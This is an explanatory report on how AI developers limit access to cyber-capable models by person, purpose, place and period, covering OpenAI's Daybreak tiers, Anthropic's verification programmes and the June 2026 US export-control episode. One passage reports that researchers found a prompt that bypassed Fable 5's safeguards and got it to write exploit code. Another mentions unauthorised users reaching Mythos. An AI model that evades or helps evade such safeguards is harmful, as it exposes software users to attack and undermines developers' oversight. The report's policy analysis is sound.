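# Time limits and place limits on permission to use dangerous AI capabilities

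## What is a time-limited or place-limited permission to use an AI capability?

A time-limited or place-limited permission to use an AI capability lets a named person or organisation use a model that its developer withholds from the public, but only for a set period or on certain systems or premises. Developers give such permissions when a model is good at work that helps attackers as much as defenders. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to roughly 50 organisations instead, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026).

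Take a smaller case, an invented one. A developer lets a hospital's security team use a model that finds vulnerabilities (flaws in software that an attacker could exploit) on the hospital's own network for 30 days. That permission is a grant, and the limits written into it are its scope. There are five:

- Person: the eight members of the security team, and nobody else at the hospital.
- Capability: finding flaws, but not writing the code that exploits them.
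- Purpose: repairing the hospital's own software.
- Place: the hospital's own network. In other grants the place might be the building or the country the user works from.
- Period: 30 days, starting on 1 June.

A user can break one limit while keeping to the other four. For example, an engineer who points the model at a supplier's billing server on day five is an authorized person using a permitted capability for a defensive purpose within the permitted period, but the permission doesn't cover that server.

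The time limit is the easiest one for drafters to leave out. According to OpenAI's public description of Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, an approval is tied to a named organisation and project and to systems the customer may lawfully test. The description gives no standard end date. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI. Nine stated who was eligible, but six did not state how long access would last. Most of these programmes provide ordinary research credits and seats, and a private award letter may contain a date missing from the public terms, so the count is only weak evidence about permissions for hazardous capabilities.

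Lavinda's paper also shows why it matters when a period starts. Lavinda had won a 25-seat AI workspace, but university policy required a review before staff could use even free AI tools, and 18 days after the request there was still no substantive answer. A similar delay would use up more than half of the hospital's grant period before anyone had scanned a machine.

### Structured access, and why the developer keeps the weights

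Someone must be able to enforce the limits on a permission after the user has started work. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) described an arrangement that makes this possible, which he named structured access. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, and users send it tasks remotely. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. An early example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and decided the rest case by case. It could also monitor users and cut off those who broke the rules.

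Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern the "who, what, when, where, why, how" of using the system. This list covers all five limits of scope and adds the manner of use, such as a cap on the number of queries. Some use controls are built into the model, which may lack a dangerous skill or refuse to apply it. Others are part of the procedure around the model. For example, a developer that does not want its model used for medical diagnosis can vet applicants and reject those who plan to use it that way. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building a copy that is not subject to the use controls.

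Shevlane writes at length about who, what and why, but says very little about when and where. Later writers mostly do the same. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) discuss which groups get which style of access to which parts of a model in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about giving cyber defenders a head start, discusses who can use which capabilities "under which conditions". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reserves the most capable systems for vetted organisations and purposes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives time its own heading, but covers how long outside testers need with a model, not when their access should stop.

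These limits depend on the developer keeping the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to itself. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Shevlane argues that no partial disclosure avoids this problem, because a user who knows enough to do the useful things also knows enough to do the harmful ones. Researchers at Microsoft tried a partial release with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users then either got no text or found substitute code online and could use the full chatbot.

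Shevlane points out that a developer cannot take back information it has shared, and that the recipient can easily pass it on. If the hospital had received the weights, its copy would still work on day 31 and in any other building. Kembery and colleagues similarly argue that when anyone can download a model, one bad decision creates a risk everywhere, indefinitely.

A developer can limit a local copy by issuing a licence key that works only for a set time, or by encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key. Shevlane rates licence keys as less secure than control through a server, and the developer can't see what the user is doing. Some products, such as self-driving cars, need a local copy because they cannot rely on an internet connection. A security team at a desk can rely on one, and if all its requests pass through the developer's machines, the developer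 can check the account and date each time and can change the permission later. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* presents this as a partial answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they are clear.

Even if a developer keeps a model's weights, a user can collect the model's answers and train a new model on them, which is why Shevlane suggests quotas on queries. Keeping the weights also lets the developer decide who may use a powerful tool, and the developer may have a commercial interest in that decision. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, though this answers the objection only where they do. Shevlane also argues that open release spreads the freedom to use a technology without giving anyone a say in how others use it.

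### Four things that can end

If someone reports that the hospital's access "expired on 30 June", at least four things could have ended, and one can end without the others.

The law or policy that allows permissions to be granted can end before the permissions themselves do. A developer may close its programme, or a legislature may let a statute lapse, while permissions already given continue. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) quotes an early example. When the US Congress passed its first bankruptcy law in 1800, it intended the law to last about five years and provided that its expiry should not prevent "the complete execution of any commission" already issued. Under a provision like this, called a transition clause, existing permissions may continue unchanged after the law ends.

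The individual grant can end while the programme continues for everyone else. Most people would probably read the report about the hospital this way.

The technical ability to use a model can end before the permission does or continue after it. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber, one of its specialised security models, from its programming interface on 1 February 2027, and even customers with approval to use it will no longer be able to do so there. Access that outlasts permission is more worrying. If the hospital's 30 days run out and nobody disables the team's credential (the digital key the system checks before letting them in), the team can still use the model after its permission has ended.

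Finally, an end date cannot undo the effects of past use: what the team learned, the files it saved, and the flaws it found. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied the large US technology firms that received early access to Mythos Preview. These firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional vulnerabilities. If Anthropic had then withdrawn the model, the repairs would have remained, and so would the gap in software security that Mosk finds opening between firms in different countries.

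That case is the less harmful one, because Mosk counts flaws that somebody disclosed. A list of unrepaired flaws on a laptop is more dangerous, because it threatens the hospital and every other hospital running the same software until someone patches them. That can take a very long time. One of the bugs Mythos Preview found in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old.

So anyone who says that access expired has to specify which of the four ended. The hospital's lawyer, its network engineer and the developer could all truthfully report that access expired on 30 June but mean three different events, and none of their reports would cover the laptop.

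### Expiry, revocation and two ways to fail

A permission can end by expiry, on a set date without anyone having to act, or by revocation, when someone decides to withdraw it. Internet security engineers have worked with this distinction for decades. Websites and users prove their identity with certificates, which are signed digital statements that a particular key belongs to a particular party. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) sets out a standard in which every certificate carries two dates, "not before" and "not after". Any system that receives a certificate can read these dates and reject an expired one without contacting anyone else.

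Revoking a certificate takes more work than letting it expire. If an employee leaves or a thief copies a key, the issuer has to learn of it, decide to act, and add the certificate to a published list of revoked certificates, which other systems must then fetch and check. If the issuer publishes a new list only once a week, a revoked certificate may keep working for up to a week. Online checks shorten the delay, but they still depend on someone reporting the problem.

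Each method therefore makes up for a weakness in the other. If one of the hospital's engineers resigns on day 12, only revocation can end that person's access that day. If nobody remembers to revoke it, the access still ends when the permission expires on day 30. A shorter period reduces how long someone keeps access after a forgotten revocation, which is why some credentials last only minutes or hours.

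Grants can fail through scope creep or repeated renewal. Scope creep is the use of a permission for purposes, people or places it was not given for, as when the hospital's team starts to scan its suppliers. This breaks a limit, so in principle it could be detected in a log. Repeated renewal breaks no limit, because each extension is valid. If the hospital keeps asking for another 30 days, after three years it has an effectively permanent permission that nobody decided to give. The two failures can also reinforce each other, since every renewal is a chance to add a few users or one more network.

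### Does an end date force a decision?

People who favour end dates expect them to make someone reconsider the decision. Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument in the Federalist Papers, the 1787–88 essays defending the US Constitution, which limits army funding to two years at a time. Hamilton wrote that legislators would have to reconsider the army at least that often, "by a formal vote in the face of their constituents", and that each vote would give the opposition a chance to alert the public.

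Gersen, a legal scholar broadly sympathetic to temporary laws, writes that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if nobody acts. That difference can matter a great deal because acting is hard. In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that a tax law should have an end date because otherwise the president or a single chamber could block its repeal. Similarly, when an AI grant expires after 30 days, the customer has to make the case for renewing it, rather than someone at the developer having to build a case against the customer to end an open-ended grant.

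Gersen argues that end dates help most when the first decision is likely to be wrong, and that a permanent rule is better when it is likely to be right. A first decision about access to a model that is only a few weeks old seems likely to be wrong. But Gersen concedes that legislators may pass temporary laws more easily than permanent ones, and may look at them less closely when they come up for renewal.

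The opposing view starts from that concession. Eyal-Cohen (2021), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, argues that temporary laws can build up inertia. Congress created a tax credit for business research in 1981 and set it to expire at the end of 1985. It lapsed, Congress revived it retroactively, and after many more extensions Congress made it permanent. By then almost 18,000 companies were collecting over $12.5 billion through it. Without anyone planning it, companies had learned to use the credit, trade associations had organised around it, and each extension had made the next one harder to refuse. Kysar (2011), another legal scholar, doubts that end dates tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

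This could happen at the hospital. By day 30 the team has built its repair schedule around the model, and perhaps dropped the outside firm that used to test the network. The need also lasts longer than a month. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, Robert Eardley, chief information officer of University Hospitals in Cleveland, expects hospitals to have to update their systems continuously from now on. An official who declines to renew would take away a defence that the hospital now relies on, and would get the blame for the next break-in.

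Still, inertia does not always keep a law in force, and Eyal-Cohen does not claim that it does. The US ban on certain assault weapons ended on schedule in 2004. Congress suspended, repealed and revived a tax credit for business investment, the model for the research credit, before abolishing it for good in 1986. Eyal-Cohen argues that the investment credit ended because it had a poor reputation and never built up the same momentum, whereas industry groups, scientists and both parties supported the research credit.

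Both sides accept that an end date puts the burden of acting on those who want to continue. They disagree about how heavy that burden is once the users are organised. A security team with a good record and a standing request form may find it easy to renew. If end dates force decisions, we would expect reviewers to reject or narrow some renewals because of what they learned during the period. If renewal becomes a habit, we would expect them to approve nearly all requests after little review, and the scope of the permission to grow.

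## How do AI companies now limit access to their most hazardous models?

OpenAI and Anthropic both check who their customers are and give those who pass a model that refuses less. OpenAI started in February 2026 with a pilot named Trusted Access for Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" can come from someone who wants to fix the code or attack it, and restrictions aimed at attackers had also hindered defenders. In April, the company added tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained to accept more security work. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). By late 2026, the programme had become part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products.

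### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI runs four levels of access, which differ mainly in which models refuse less:

- Standard: any user, with ordinary safeguards. This covers reviewing code for flaws and patching it.
- Blue: approved individuals and organisations, for work such as malware analysis and incident response. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse less, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its ordinary safeguards.
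- Red: approved organisations only, apart from a few exceptions, for advanced security testing. GPT-6.2 Astra refuses less, and customers can also use the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber.
- GPT-6 Cyber: Red customers that OpenAI has separately approved for this model.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* suggests that new customers ask the model for a demonstration attack on one published flaw, to run only on their own machine. The model may build the attack if Daybreak is on, but with ordinary safeguards it may refuse and offer a program that checks for the flaw instead.

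For customers who use the API (the interface through which their own software sends requests), OpenAI ties a Daybreak approval to particular projects as well as to the organisation. An outside firm verifies the business, and OpenAI then makes its own checks. Each API key belongs to one project, and only keys from approved projects give access. Customers cannot turn Daybreak on for their default project, so they need a separate one.

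Even after approval, every Daybreak control is off by default until an administrator enables it for chosen staff or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user must then turn on a switch before making a request, while API customers choose the setting in the request itself. Some older models keep their earlier behaviour in products that have no switch. The switch stops an engineer from using the less guarded model by accident, but it does little to prevent deliberate misuse, because the engineer controls it.

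For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default also requires API customers to supply an allowlist of network addresses. Its servers reject requests from any other address, so a thief who copied a customer's API key could not use it from home. According to OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT*, the same feature is optional in ordinary ChatGPT workspaces and available only on business and university plans.

Daybreak is for internal use, so customers may not resell it, build it into a product or pass outsiders' requests through it. They may also use it only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Keeping public traffic and security work in separate projects helps a company follow the internal-use rule, but OpenAI warns that enabling a project does not make customer-facing use acceptable.

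For the second, OpenAI depends heavily on the customer's honesty. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example has GPT-6 Cyber, and one of its engineers uses the model on a supplier's billing server. The request comes from an approved organisation, an enabled project and a listed address, so it passes all three checks. The allowlist covers the address a request comes from, not the server it targets. Some filters stay on after approval, and OpenAI may still block a request that looks high-risk or ambiguous. A filter might catch an obvious attack, but it can't check whether the supplier gave the hospital permission.

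Under the contract terms in OpenAI's *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*, a customer may give access only to its own staff who have a valid need for it. The customer is responsible for everything anyone does with its credentials and must report suspected misuse immediately. OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

### Anthropic's two versions of one model

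According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, with different safeguards for each. Fable is open to the public, but classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests) block or limit its work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for users Anthropic has vetted.

AI companies can send a high-risk request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic announced the first Fable model in June 2026, it routed some high-risk questions to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). By September, Fable 5.1 could redirect biology questions to Claude Opus 5. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises scientists to record when this happens, because otherwise they may not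 know which model produced a result.

The filters seem to reduce performance only slightly outside the risky areas. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered. These scores don't show how much the filters reduce performance in cybersecurity, where they are meant to block requests and where Anthropic gives only Mythos's scores for the new model.

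Users who need what Fable blocks can apply to one of two programmes. The Cyber Verification Program relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so the ordinary biology filters still apply to a security team that joins it. The Life Sciences Verification Program, the equivalent for biologists, was invitation-only in September 2026, but researchers could apply by the time Mythos 5.2 came out in November. Anthropic's product page for the model lists no tiers, user caps or end date for the biology programme.

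The cyber programme has much more detailed rules. Until October 2026 it had a single level, which covered the Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, and all of them include Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

- Defense Access is for security teams and individual researchers, and has no default cap on users.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test defences. It allows up to 75 users.
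- Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working).

Anthropic attaches each approval, which it calls a grant, to a workspace, a section of the customer's account with its own members. If an organisation exceeds its user cap, every workspace loses access until the number of users is back within the cap, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. Administrators count towards the cap. An organisation can add users without a new application, but in the two upper tiers they must belong to the team named in the original application. Counting users doesn't show which team they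 belong to, so Anthropic has to trust the customer to follow this rule.

The set of models a customer can use can also grow after approval. When Anthropic introduced the tiers, it said each would include "new models moving forward", and it added Mythos 5.2 to them the following month. A customer vetted for one model may therefore receive a stronger one without another review. OpenAI is stricter at the top of its range, because approval for Daybreak Red does not include access to GPT-6 Cyber.

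### Which limits does software enforce?

OpenAI also publishes terms for a biology programme. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, vetted organisations may use its general models for the research they described in their application, and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. GPT-Rosalind, a more capable biology model, requires a separate request. The table compares this programme with the two cybersecurity programmes on the five limits of a grant's scope.

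| Limit | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI biology programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Software: approved organisation, project and staff roles. Contract: staff with a valid need | Software: approved organisation and workspace or role, with caps in the upper tiers. Contract: members of the named team | Contract: the vetted organisation |
| Capability | Software: tier, model approval and a switch | Software: safeguards set by tier | Software: general models only |
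| Purpose | Contract, with filters as a partial check | Contract, with filters and monitoring as a partial check | Contract |
| Place | Software: address allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber's API, optional in ChatGPT business workspaces. Contract: only systems the customer owns or may test | Software: optional address allowlist on Enterprise plans. Contract: by default, only the customer's own systems and independent bug hunting | Not set |
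| Period | Not set | Not set for the grant. Software: API keys last at most seven days where Anthropic still allows them | Not set |

The developer's servers can enforce limits on person and capability because every request shows which account sent it and which model it is for. Purpose and target are harder to check because they depend on facts outside the request, such as who owns a targeted server. Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* is the source for the optional allowlist in Anthropic's column.

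The bottom row is empty because none of the three programmes sets an expiry date for its approvals. This gap has no similar technical explanation, since a date is probably the easiest of the five limits for a server to check.

### Is there really no end date?

OpenAI gives no end date for a Daybreak approval in its overview, onboarding guide, troubleshooting advice or participant terms. The terms require a customer to keep its information accurate "during the term in which TAC is used" (TAC is Trusted Access for Cyber), but don't specify that term's length. They are part of a wider services agreement, so access presumably ends when that agreement does. A large customer may have privately negotiated an end date.

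An approval letter that a customer received in September 2026 gives more direct evidence about Anthropic. The letter, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), ties the approval to one organisation's account and to the uses described in the application. Anthropic can revoke or narrow the permission if the customer goes beyond those uses, but the letter gives no end date. This is only one letter, and it predates the three tiers, but Anthropic's December rules also give no end date or schedule for repeat checks.

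Several other rules could be mistaken for an end date or a repeat check. For example, OpenAI will retire GPT-5.5-Cyber in February 2027, just under nine months after the limited preview described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). OpenAI tells customers to move to the most capable cyber model available to them, which for many will be stronger than the retired one.

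Anthropic's seven-day limit applies only to the API key, not to the customer's permission to use the model. The customer creates a new key each week, and Anthropic does not reconsider the permission each time. The limit protects against theft, since a stolen key soon stops working. Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access from 15 December 2026, and it already requires customers in the upper tiers to turn them off in its console, the site where they manage API access.

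OpenAI removes some people automatically. Individuals can lose their approval if they switch off the required account security or no longer have a registered hardware key, a small physical device for signing in. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to meet these conditions. Anyone who loses access this way has to verify their identity and apply again, and may not be approved. These conditions continually test account security, but a user who keeps meeting them can go for years without anyone asking whether they still need the model.

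Some individual Daybreak users received emails asking them to verify themselves again. OpenAI says the emails followed a technical error in its verification process and that people whose access had not changed could ignore the issue, so the emails do not appear to have been part of a periodic review.

Organisations in OpenAI's cyber and biology programmes must still tell the company when the information in their application changes. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* also requires applicants to be willing to answer further questions after they get access, though OpenAI sets no schedule for asking them. The biology form asks customers to confirm that they have internal safeguards such as periodic access reviews, but customers carry these out themselves. If the hospital disbands its security team and tells nobody, none of these rules would prompt OpenAI to review its permission.

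Government users' access comes closest to having a built-in end. OpenAI limits it to work that supports an approved government mission, environment or protected infrastructure, and a mission can finish. But the terms do not specify who decides that a mission has finished, or what happens to the access then.

### Does the growth since April 2026 show scope creep?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which initially gave access to Mythos Preview to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. That month a small group used the model without authorisation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

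On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in fields such as power and healthcare, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Fable 5 followed a week later. A US government directive then interrupted access for part of June. In August Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, and began working with security companies to build the model into their products. The three tiers followed in October. An independent researcher with a paid subscription and a passport can now apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

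OpenAI chose wide access earlier than Anthropic. In April it was already planning for thousands of users, when Anthropic was admitting only about 40 organisations by Axios' count in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred identity checks that it could increasingly automate.

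Anthropic issued new permissions to new users, as it had said it would, so none of this growth is scope creep in the strict sense. In April, the company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it intended the work to "grow in scope and continue for many months", and that it hoped eventually to offer models of this class at scale, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. OpenAI also promised to keep expanding its programme and to strengthen its safeguards as capability increases.

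It is harder to say whether better safeguards justified each step. They don't explain the expansion of 2 June, when Anthropic went from about 50 organisations to about 200. Anthropic admitted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber abilities. The expansion makes sense only if vetting was the main protection.

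It seems odd that Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after that admission. It probably did so by accepting cruder filters. Anthropic had written that safeguards needed to be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to hinder defenders. With Fable 5, it gave up much of that precision and blocked cyber work that could serve either side.

The August step has a clearer link to a new control. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from users who can instruct the model directly, and that a user who receives only a patch or an alert has much less chance to steer it. Claude Security users choose which code to scan and get back a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic thus gave more people access but let each of them do less. The argument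 is reasonable, though a list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, so the lower risk depends on customers scanning only their own code.

Anthropic has judged its own safeguards throughout. Its April announcement set no standard the safeguards had to meet before access widened, such as a maximum share of dangerous requests that could get through. Without one, outsiders can see that controls and access grew together, but can't tell whether the controls were good enough or whether Anthropic would have delayed wider access if they hadn't been.

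The permitted purposes have widened too. In April, Glasswing partners were to scan their own systems and open-source software. In May, Anthropic relaxed its disclosure rules so that partners could share their findings with regulators and the public, as Quartz (2026) reported. By October, security firms could apply to use the model on their customers' systems, but applications for customer-facing products remained closed. Two months later, Anthropic was accepting applications for some of those products, though each service or product needs its own approval.

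When Anthropic introduced its access tiers in October, it moved Glasswing organisations into Specialized Access, the tier for the most sensitive work. New applicants to that tier go through an in-depth review with the US government, but existing members did not need reapproval for current models, according to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic had checked these organisations when they first joined, some only four months earlier, so a second full review may have seemed wasteful. But the change of programme was a natural time to ask whether each of the roughly 200 organisations still needed the model.

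## What happened when the US government restricted access in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Each restriction ended within three weeks. The practice of letting officials test models before release began before these restrictions and has no end date.

### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a review that AI developers could join voluntarily. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide whether a model's cyber abilities made it a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners",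 which the government and the developer would choose together. Nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days run before a model's release to trusted partners, although press reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order limits the government's head start to those 30 days but doesn't limit how long trusted partners may have a model before everyone else does. It also doesn't define a trusted partner, and it has no expiry date.

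### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5, the public version, that bypassed its safeguards and led it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of the Amazon report and sent Anthropic a directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June.

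The directive was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. The requirement applied "until further notice" (quoted in NewsTimes, 2026). It had no expiry date, so it would end only if it was revoked.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The letters are fast partly because so few people have to approve them. S&P Global (2026) reported that the three departments did not review this one.

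### Why did a rule about nationality shut everyone out?

US export law broadly defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident (green-card holder), wherever they live, and any company not incorporated in the United States. Someone working in California on a temporary visa is therefore a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that if a company releases controlled technology to such a worker, the law treats the release as an export to the worker's home country, known as a "deemed export". The directive therefore also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

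Anthropic says it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Because the directive took effect immediately, the company switched both models off for everyone. A request's network address shows at best the user's rough location, not their nationality. Filtering by location would have let in a Canadian working in Ohio and blocked an American working in Toronto.

Many requests also come from software rather than from an identifiable person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that foreign staff and contractors might be using the models through internal tools or automated agents. Suppose two of the eight engineers at the hospital in the earlier example held work visas. Removing their logins would not have been enough if the hospital's code-checking tool still sent their work to Fable.

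This explains the shutdown of Fable 5 well, since Anthropic had released it to the general public. It explains the shutdown of Mythos 5 less well, because only a few vetted partners had that model. Anthropic could have asked them to keep foreign staff from using it, though probably not by that evening. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but offers no evidence.

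### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable 5, although it was the more dangerous model. Mythos 5 was going to organisations the government had approved, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The second letter was also much easier to comply with, because Anthropic already controlled access by organisation but could not check nationality.

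OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners the same day. Two White House offices had asked it to limit the release, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* called the preview a "short-term step" and said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

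The Commerce Department lifted its remaining controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic set no end date for any of them. It had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing.

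After the controls ended, the government still had some say over who could use Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials to extend access to the other members of Project Glasswing.

GPT-5.6 stayed restricted for 13 days, until OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. During that time, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month before the preview began, so officials had some view of it for roughly six weeks before the public release. The order's 30-day limit would have allowed this because it covers only the time before trusted partners get access.

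### Was the government right to be worried?

Freifeld and Shepardson reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick's letter cited a risk of military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern using the models. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same abilities, with safeguards that Anthropic admits it probably cannot make perfect. If those safeguards were failing, the government had good reason not to wait for a framework that was still seven weeks away.

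Some of the directive's critics accept part of the case for it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the worldwide licence requirement unprecedented, but finds that the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

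The evidence that the safeguards were failing is much weaker. Anthropic tried the exploit from the Amazon report on eight other models, and all of them could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small older model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese one. If that is right, the technique gave a foreign intelligence service nothing it couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this result. But Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

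Kessler told the House committee that the government makes its own assessments of such risks. But the letter gave Anthropic no details of the concern, so outsiders cannot compare the government's assessment with the company's tests. A short pause to check the Amazon report seems defensible, but a rule that treated a bank in London like a Chinese intelligence agency is harder to defend, particularly when one of the two legal provisions behind it concerns military intelligence users in specific countries.

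The government may also have lacked the legal power to restrict access this way. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the model weights. The department could reply that a user can collect enough answers to train a copy. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, that argument would probably fail, because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code (the form of a program that a computer runs), even though engineers can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work.

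One Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it had the power to impose them.

### Did later models go through the same process?

Government testing before release continued after June, but there is no clear sign that customer-by-customer approval did. Testing had begun well before the order. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic had worked with the government on it for nearly two years, and that in May the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that Google said in July it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

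Officials presented the finished framework to companies on 4 August. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that open models are exempt, though officials were considering whether to include them.

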